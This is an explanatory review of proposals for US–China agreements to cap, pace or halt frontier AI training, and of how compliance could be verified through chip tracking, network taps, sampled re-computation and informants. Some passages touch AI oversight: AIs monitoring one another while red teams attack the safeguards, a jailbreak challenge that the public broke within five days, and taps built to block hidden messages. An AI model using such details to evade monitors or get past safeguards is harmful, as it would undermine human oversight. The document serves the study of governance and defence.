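A stricter agreement would let developers train large models only while auditors were satisfied. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most are based on training compute, because authorities can detect it, measure it and cut off access to it. The proposals differ on how much compute should trigger the rules. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10<sup>23</sup>, Trager and his co-authors 10<sup>24</sup>, and the campaign group PauseAI 10<sup>25</sup>. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest and equals the threshold at which European Union law treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

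Some plans add stricter levels. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory go above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and nobody above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Miotti and Wasil would review the threshold at least once a year to keep up with better algorithms, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need changing every couple of months.

There is a deeper disagreement about whether governments should have to prove that a model is dangerous or developers should have to prove that it is safe. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need proof of danger before they stop a company, and wants tests that would convince them, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers show that their models are safe, as companies in other dangerous industries must, though they accept that nobody can yet explain how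 a model reaches its conclusions. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because training would then continue under Righetti's approach and stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would work as follows:

1. National AI safety institutes set the compute threshold and revise it.
2. Cloud companies report how much compute their customers use, so that authorities can spot runs above the threshold.
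3. Public auditors examine each such model at intervals during training, including its inner workings.
4. Accredited private auditors check the developer's protection against theft and its handling of risk.
5. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, governments make sure that development pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military and civilian models, and both the United States and China would need to join. It would reduce time pressure, secrecy and the risk of theft. But it wouldn't make winning the race less attractive, and developers could keep improving models below the threshold.

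In the power-station case, auditors would find the ability at a scheduled check, and the US government would have to stop the run. The Chinese company could continue until its own model reached the same point. If the Americans solved the problem within six months, they would keep some of their lead. If not, the Chinese institute would face the same decision about the Chinese company, and a lenient judgment would put that company ahead. The leader usually reaches each new danger first, so it has the most to lose from an honest audit. The treaty therefore depends on the institutes being equally strict, and they would have to rely on tests that are still unreliable.

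### Limits on the speed of progress

Governments could also slow all AI developers down before any particular model proved dangerous. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but did not say how pacing should work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when developers in a given place may build AI above a certain level of capability.

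States could agree to cap training compute. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below what companies normally use would not stop progress, because data and algorithms would still improve. States could also limit the share of compute that companies use for research. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. A company that had been using half its compute for research would have to cut its research compute by 60%. Once its total compute reached two and a half times its original level, it would be using as much for research as before, and that amount could keep growing.

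A lasting limit would need both the United States and China, but Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, he expects an American slowdown to slow China too. If he is wrong, the United States could lose its lead while waiting for China to join.

The most detailed plan is a fictional scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, calls joint regulation with China the plan's linchpin. In the story, a series of alarming jumps in AI capability convinces the US government that it has lost control of events. The scenario is a recommendation, so it doesn't show that governments would react this way.

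Any limit also needs rules for loosening it. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. The paper recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for development to continue safely. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider suddenly started building one.

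A shorter measure would apply only when AI progress was about to accelerate sharply. The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for the research group Forethought, suggests that the United States commit in advance to stop frontier development for a month once an expert panel decides that this point has come. Countries that verifiably stopped too could attend a convention to draft treaties. MacAskill argues that a country more than a month ahead could pause and keep its lead, and that the pause would reduce the risk of theft or attack. But if AI went from that point to superintelligence within days, the convention would start too late.

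Pacing gives safety researchers more time, and rules on research compute can slow AI that speeds up AI research. But each side would still gain from coming first, so each would still have a reason to cheat. In the power-station case, both companies would probably discover the ability later than they would without the rules. The discovery wouldn't automatically stop either of them, but the two governments could refuse to raise the compute cap at the next review. That would hold back both companies, whereas an audit would at first stop only the American one.

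### One joint project

The most demanding arrangement would replace rival projects with a shared one. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Member countries would ban all other training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and have cloud companies enforce the ban. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

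MAGIC would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4 but provably safe. It would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded, and otherwise wait for new breakthroughs. Members would share the benefits, probably starting with scientific discoveries. The proposal acknowledges that a single centre could slow innovation and that a wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, but it doesn't address whether governments would accept the plan. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil pair MAGIC with a global compute cap so that MAGIC would have no rivals.

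Some joint projects would still let rivals compete. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which in its simplest form would only supply compute for large research projects. That could widen access to AI, but it would not reduce companies' incentive to race.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes a project modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founding countries. The leader of each founding country could shut down the data centres, which would make it harder for the United States to seize the project.

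China would not be a founding member, because MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse to include it, but China could join later. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more power to stop and start development. The project could end the race among American companies but worsen the race with China.

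Even a project that included China would have problems. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warn that a central institution may be slow and brittle, and that strict rules discourage countries from joining. A joint laboratory could also make a dangerous mistake, and Scholefield and colleagues would include one in the audits they propose.

If every leading country belonged, a joint project would reduce more of the aggravating factors than any other arrangement here. In the power-station case, the project's staff could stop for as long as they needed, because no rival would be six months behind. The members would still have to decide who, if anyone, could use the ability, and a single theft could give it to an outsider. If China stayed out, it would face much the same danger as without an agreement, but from a larger opponent.

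### Can light measures lead to stronger ones?

The main objection to hotlines and shared research is that they leave the incentive to race intact. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead and on how much each side fears the other's victory. A hotline doesn't change the lead and may do little to reduce the fear. Governments could also cite it as evidence that they had acted, and put off harder measures.

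Supporters reply that contacts made now would help governments agree on stronger rules later. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States and China don't need to trust each other to begin, only to see that losing control of AI would hurt them both. It suggests that China's Communist Party may worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about its own companies. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* compares a future AI emergency to the Cuban missile crisis and predicts that leaders will have to use whatever people, tests and plans already exist, because they will not have years to build expertise.

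This reply works best if the race is a stag hunt, because regular contact could reduce each country's doubts about the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, contact would help only if it led to inspections and penalties. Nobody has tested whether limited agreements on frontier AI lead to more demanding ones.

Some light measures would produce things a stronger agreement needs, such as a shared definition of danger, tests that both sides accept, and records of who uses large amounts of compute. Scholefield and colleagues note that countries can require audits and compute reports at home before any treaty exists. If the power-station model then appeared, officials would at least know which company was training it, how much compute it was using, and whom to call in the other government.

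## What would an agreement to halt frontier development contain?

Audits and incident reports matter only once somebody has built a worrying model, whereas a halt would stop the work earlier. If a halt had been in force, neither the American company in the power-station example nor its Chinese rival could legally have started training.

The most detailed text for such an agreement is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They published it in November 2025, and a shorter conference version followed in July 2026. The treaty has fifteen articles, with notes explaining the reasons for each and describing older treaties with similar clauses. It would bar everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. It defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and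 carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that capability, so the treaty would treat any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### A coalition with two leaders

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could later admit others. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the records, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The United States and China could each veto any action by the technical body.

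Scher and colleagues give the two countries this much power because most frontier development happens there. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore try to bring in every other state.

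Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and has a disputed status. The draft's notes suggest a precedent from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

### What developers could no longer train

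Scher and colleagues propose limiting training compute. They would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Anyone could carry out a training run below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without permission. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

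The draft would ban training runs smaller than those used for the frontier models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was then near the state of the art, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times the cap. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Many of them have public weights, so governments can't stop people from running them, but a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training would stop anyone from improving them much. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, which closes the gap left by thresholds that count only the main training run. It doesn't count better prompts, because they leave the model's parameters unchanged.

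### How many chips a government would have to find

An inspector can count chips, but can't see from outside a building how many operations (FLOP) a training run uses. A run's length is its total operations divided by the product of the number of chips and the speed of each chip. Nvidia's H100, the chip that the draft uses as its unit, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second if it runs at 40% of its rated speed. At that speed, a thousand chips would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 29 days, and sixteen would need about five years.

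Scher and colleagues assume a faster rate of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, because developers can train with less precise numbers, which chips process more quickly. The table shows both rates and the draft's assessment of how hard each size of cluster would be to find.

| H100 chips | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second | Time at the draft's rate | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
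|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Likely to be a challenge |

A ban on runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be of little use if people could keep 1,000 secret chips, because they could break it within a month. To make a secret run take at least a year, governments would have to know about every cluster of more than about 79 chips at the slower rate, or 32 at the faster one. The draft is stricter and requires owners to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Because the limit is on capacity, owners of faster chips would have to declare smaller clusters.

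At the computing rate the draft uses, 16 chips reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could still do a run that requires approval and go undetected. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size had so far seemed harmless.

People could also try to combine small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips working together perfectly would reach the cap in about a week at the faster rate. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work on the same task. It also restricts research into training methods that would work across scattered sites.

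Owners would have 120 days to declare their clusters and move them to approved sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, while owners of small clusters would send their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely. But an appendix to the draft has a slower timetable, in which authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, more than 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. A hidden cluster of 90 chips could complete a banned run in just over four months, so the treaty would be weakest in its first two years.

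The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards. The council could limit annual global chip production so that no member could stockpile chips for a breakout, in which a party that had agreed to hold back tries, secretly or openly, to build stronger AI quickly.

### What people could still do with AI

Under a halt on development, companies could keep running their existing AI models, as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips were not training new ones. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, could also continue. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose some benefits of stronger AI, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that the United States would give up its lead.

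They would allow people to keep using existing models because, in August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that just running those models could bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if developers built AI that could automate much of AI research before a halt began, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

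The judgement already looks doubtful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says it is plausible that today's models need only more post-training to become superhuman AI researchers. The draft's limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP might prevent that training, but only if developers had not already done it when the treaty took effect. A halt will therefore have to regulate more if governments wait longer.

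### Why a fixed cap weakens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued during a halt, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve after one year what had taken 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the start, and after a little over four years what had taken 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The limit on undeclared chips would weaken at the same rate. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years it would be less than one chip, and governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

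Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft's numbers also reflect the algorithms of mid-2025, so at the usual rate of progress, a training run at the cap in December 2026 would produce a model that would have taken about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in August 2025. That is roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, one of the models the cap would originally have ruled out.

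The usual rate may be out of date. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the main training run, and loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

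Loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they find better algorithms, so this does not mean that a compute cap now weakens seven times as fast. Observers disagree about which mattered more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who thinks that a large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. A compute cap would not limit those efficiency gains.

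A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a stock of unused computing power at once. If so, the steep fall may not last. The new trend covers less than a year of one company's models, too little to settle the matter. But if gw is right, a halt that stopped large training runs while research continued could lead to the same kind of jump when it ended or a country broke it.

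The draft's main answer is to restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make those chips. The technical body would decide which research could continue under supervision and which had to stop, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. They think it is feasible because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and probably only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. But a handful of people using ordinary computers to pursue an entirely different approach to AI would be much harder to notice.

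The technical body would also test members' legally trained models to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and would lower the limits if necessary. These tests would probably miss the most dangerous progress. Legal runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may use only approved methods, so a country with a secret new algorithm would have no reason to submit it.

### A cap on results instead of compute

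Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Such a limit would stay as strict as algorithms improved, because better algorithms lower the loss just as more chips do.

Loss has its own problems as a measure. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and companies split words into tokens differently. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to the limit in a simple comparison of loss per token. An independent body could correct for this with a shared test. Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model trained never to write the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors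 would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

A limit on loss would also miss what happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written for Anthropic. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

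Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a cap on loss as one part of a larger system, preferably one that also limits research. Without research limits, companies would keep discovering better methods that they could not yet use. A thief could pass these to a rival, or a company could apply them all at once when the cap rose. A cap on loss therefore doesn't avoid the question of research limits, the most controversial part of the MIRI draft.

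### States that stay out

Only members of the coalition could own large clusters of AI chips or buy the machines that make the chips. Other states could still rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else, unless the coalition decided to ban that too. A government that wanted AI for its hospitals and businesses would therefore have a reason to join.

If a state outside the coalition tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft agreement would let them sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to a member that cheated.

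Scher and colleagues think that putting these threats in writing makes them more effective and harder to abuse. They also think the treaty can't allow a single exception. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four acquired nuclear weapons. One superintelligence outside the coalition, however, could defeat the purpose of a halt. But a clause that permits attacks on nuclear powers could also start a war.

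### Plan A, a later halt at a higher level

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, puts the halt much later. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and let AI improve under joint rules until it matches top human experts. They pause development at that level in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

The MIRI draft would halt development before AI could automate AI research. Plan A would allow development to go further so that expert-level AI could work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably want what people intend. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, developers would first have AI systems monitor one another while teams of people tried to defeat the safeguards. They would then build expert-level systems that were honest and cooperative,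 though perhaps not in every situation, and use vast numbers of them to design safer systems. If this failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

The two plans therefore differ on whether people can trust expert-level AI with this work. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. They also doubt that anyone could be sure the systems were really helping. But human researchers working without them might need decades, and a halt might not last that long. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has tried to solve alignment with AI at this level.

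The plans also differ in what inspectors would have to measure. A limit on capability, set at the level of top experts, would remain relevant as algorithms improved, but inspectors would have to recognise that level before a developer passed it. A limit on compute is easier to apply, but compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a system is.

Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and want the benefits of AI without the risks. The plan's timeline may be out of date, though. In December 2026, three years before the agreement in the scenario, Larsen and colleagues wrote for the same project that slowing AI down was urgent.

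### How a halt would end

The MIRI draft treaty has no end date. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and agreed on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. The treaty itself leaves the decision to the council.

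Finke studied in more detail how a halt would end, assuming a cap on training compute that members would raise in steps. A good condition for raising the cap would track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave countries some freedom and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke considers tracking the danger the most important criterion and precedent the least, and graded the main candidate conditions as follows.

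| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the danger | Ease of verification | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Few or no AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Society and safety research are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A halt of fixed length is simple, but companies could spend it preparing to rush ahead on the day it ended. If the halt instead ended after a period with few incidents, anyone who wanted it to continue could cause more. A few years with few incidents from weaker AI would also be little evidence about the safety of stronger AI. A global project would remove much of the competition, but governments might never create it because it could become more powerful than any member state.

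Readiness is the best guide to the danger, but nobody knows how to define it. Governments could ask a council of experts to judge it, although the members might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments that appointed them. Governments could also require that AI resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected system, and none defeated it on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had accepted the first result as proof of readiness would have raised the cap too early.

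Finke would therefore leave the conditions to a new organisation. During the agreement's five years, it would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The plan follows the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before committing to specific cuts. Finke's restrictions, however, would apply from the first day.

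If the members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend Finke's agreement for two years or let it end. In a deadlock, Finke's halt would lapse, while the MIRI draft's would continue. A country that wanted to resume development could wait under Finke's version, but under MIRI's it would need the consent of its main rival. That would probably make Finke's version easier for governments to sign, but it offers less protection if alignment turns out to be hard. Finke's version would also need limits on research. At the historical rate, five years of algorithmic progress would make each unit of compute more than 200 times as effective, so even raising the cap to its old level could allow a great deal of progress at once.

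The rules for leaving early differ in a similar way. Finke chose a four-month notice period so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. That country could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues rely on members to stop an outsider, so they see less need to let members race against it. They concede that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, and mention stronger ones, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

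### Missing political will

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and the July 2026 conference version of their treaty proposal still says that the political will does not exist. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, but leaders could understand it and still distrust each other too much to sign.

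One proposal for now is a gradual approach, in which the two countries would start by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They would then tell each other about their most powerful systems and large training runs, and test ways of monitoring chips before accepting any limits.

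## How could each side check that the other complies?

Before accepting a cap on training, the United States and China would each want to know whether it could catch the other breaking the cap. Under a halt like the one in the MIRI draft, each would need to find out how many AI chips the other country has, where they are, what they are computing, which models people are running on them, and what the country's AI researchers are working on. Inspectors could start counting chips within months, but finding out what researchers are working on is much harder.

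People who design these checks assume that a government is determined to cheat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart imagine a government that secretly spends billions of dollars on breaking the agreement, employs some of the world's best hackers, and has physical access to its own chips. They want checks that would make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, Cankaya assumes that the government and all its companies are cheating together. The inspecting country may also be dishonest and could use its access to steal model weights and code. A good method therefore has to detect cheating while revealing little else to the inspectors.

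### Counting chips and following them

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. An inspector at the plant would record each chip's identity, every firm that handled it would sign for it, and the final owner would register where it was installed. If a chip left one stage and never reached the next, somebody would have to explain where it went. Secret factories are not a pressing worry. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need and only one makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

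The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those million probably belong to many owners, but if 1% of them were in one place and were as fast as H100s, they could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in one to three days. Governments could trace more chips than Epoch AI, which relies on public sources, because they can demand sales records.

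Chips could also help to show where they are. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A cheater can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The weak point is the key, since anyone who extracted it could make another machine reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips would withstand an attack by a leading state. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this kind of check as new but not invasive, and suggests that enforcing American export controls would be a chance to test such methods before an international agreement depends on them.

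### Looking for hidden data centres

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small seldom have large cooling towers, so the cluster's towers look odd in a satellite image. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed the four smaller ones. They warn that their 10,000-chip detection threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

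Electricity records can also fail to distinguish data centres from other businesses. Data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as a site with 100 chips.

Satellites could therefore help to enforce a treaty that covered only giant data centres. They can't enforce the MIRI draft, which requires owners to declare anything above 16 H100s. These figures also assume nobody is trying to hide. If a state were hiding chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Scher and Thiergart think a treaty should not depend on finding secret buildings. If governments tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began, and the hidden stock could not grow.

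### Inspectors in the building

At a declared site, inspectors would count the chips, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register, and install cameras so that nobody could move or rewire anything unseen. Scher and Thiergart think this is technically possible today. Inspectors would learn the size and layout of the site but wouldn't need to see any code. The difficulty is persuading a government to let a rival's inspectors in.

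Inspectors could also limit what the chips do by controlling the cables between them. In a large training run, chips constantly share corrections to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of corrections is roughly 200 gigabytes, while an answer to a customer is a few kilobytes of text. The owner could divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a model together.

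Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective options if countries need verification soon, because it works with existing chips. However, the slow connection would hinder permitted work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit. The limit also suits a high cap better than a low one, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by itself in three to seven and a half months.

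If inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, they can insist that the owner switch it off, and then check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that makes control of known chips reliable. It needs no new technology, but it stops every useful service the chips provide.

### Checking what the chips compute

Most technical research on verification looks for ways to leave the chips running. The usual idea is that the owner keeps a log of every job, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the jobs to see whether the log is true. In Cankaya's design, a check would work like this:

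1. Devices called network taps, placed on the cables that connect the chips to the outside, turn all the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing a single letter of the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
2. The inspecting country receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the data and records in the log which job each part belongs to.
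3. Later, the inspecting country picks some hashes at random, and the owner must produce the data behind them. Invented data would have a different hash.
4. Isolated computers inside the owner's data centre repeat the job. Each country uses machines it trusts, and a third party can add its own.
5. The machines compare their results, and only a short verdict leaves the room.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the tap in detail. A glass splitter copies everything the tap sends, so the owner can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The tap also rewrites parts of the traffic in which someone could hide a message. This makes it hard to get a secret job's results out, though it doesn't stop the job from running. It works only if guards and sensors rule out other ways to send data, such as a hidden radio.

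Checking a sample works because of simple statistics. If a share *p* of the log entries is false and inspectors check *n* entries at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If one entry in a thousand is false, 100 checks would find a false one about 10% of the time, 1,000 checks 63% of the time, and 3,000 checks 95% of the time. The number of checks needed to meet a given standard doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, but the same share of false entries hides more computation at a larger site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, one thousandth of the computation is the work of 100 chips, which is enough to reach the cap within a year. The largest sites would therefore need a stricter standard and more checks.

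Repeating a job exactly is hard because computers round numbers off, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different result. The order on an AI chip depends partly on how many requests it is handling at once. Cankaya proposes that owners log the number of requests, the type of chip and the software. With this information, Cankaya's software reproduced the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, down to the last digit. Nobody has shown that this method works at the scale of a frontier data centre.

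Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative to the isolated computers. They prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one older Nvidia chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take 100 such chips nearly seven hours. That is affordable, but frontier models are much larger, and these proofs don't yet reproduce the rounding.

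Governments could instead build the check into the hardware. In one version, a small secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory, or block jobs that have no licence. Each country would have to be sure the other had not hidden a back door in the processor. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple circuits. Cankaya's design therefore lets each side bring its own machines and compares the results.

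Hashes can also show which model is running. If the model that passed a safety test has the same hash as the model now serving customers, nobody has swapped or retrained it. Matching hashes do not show whether the test was any good.

### People who know

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might reveal it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. The payments would follow the example of an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10–30% of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials and look for contradictions in their answers. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit informants and trace payments for chips.

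These methods need no new technology and can reveal undeclared sites, but nobody knows how well they would work. If each person on a project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of 200 people did so would be 87%. With ten carefully chosen people, it would be less than 10%. So informants, like satellites, are least useful against small projects.

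### How the methods cover for one another

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Their report draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They argue that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

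The table compares the methods. The waiting times are mostly Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates, and they assume that governments seriously want the work done.

| Method | What it could reveal | Time until ready | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
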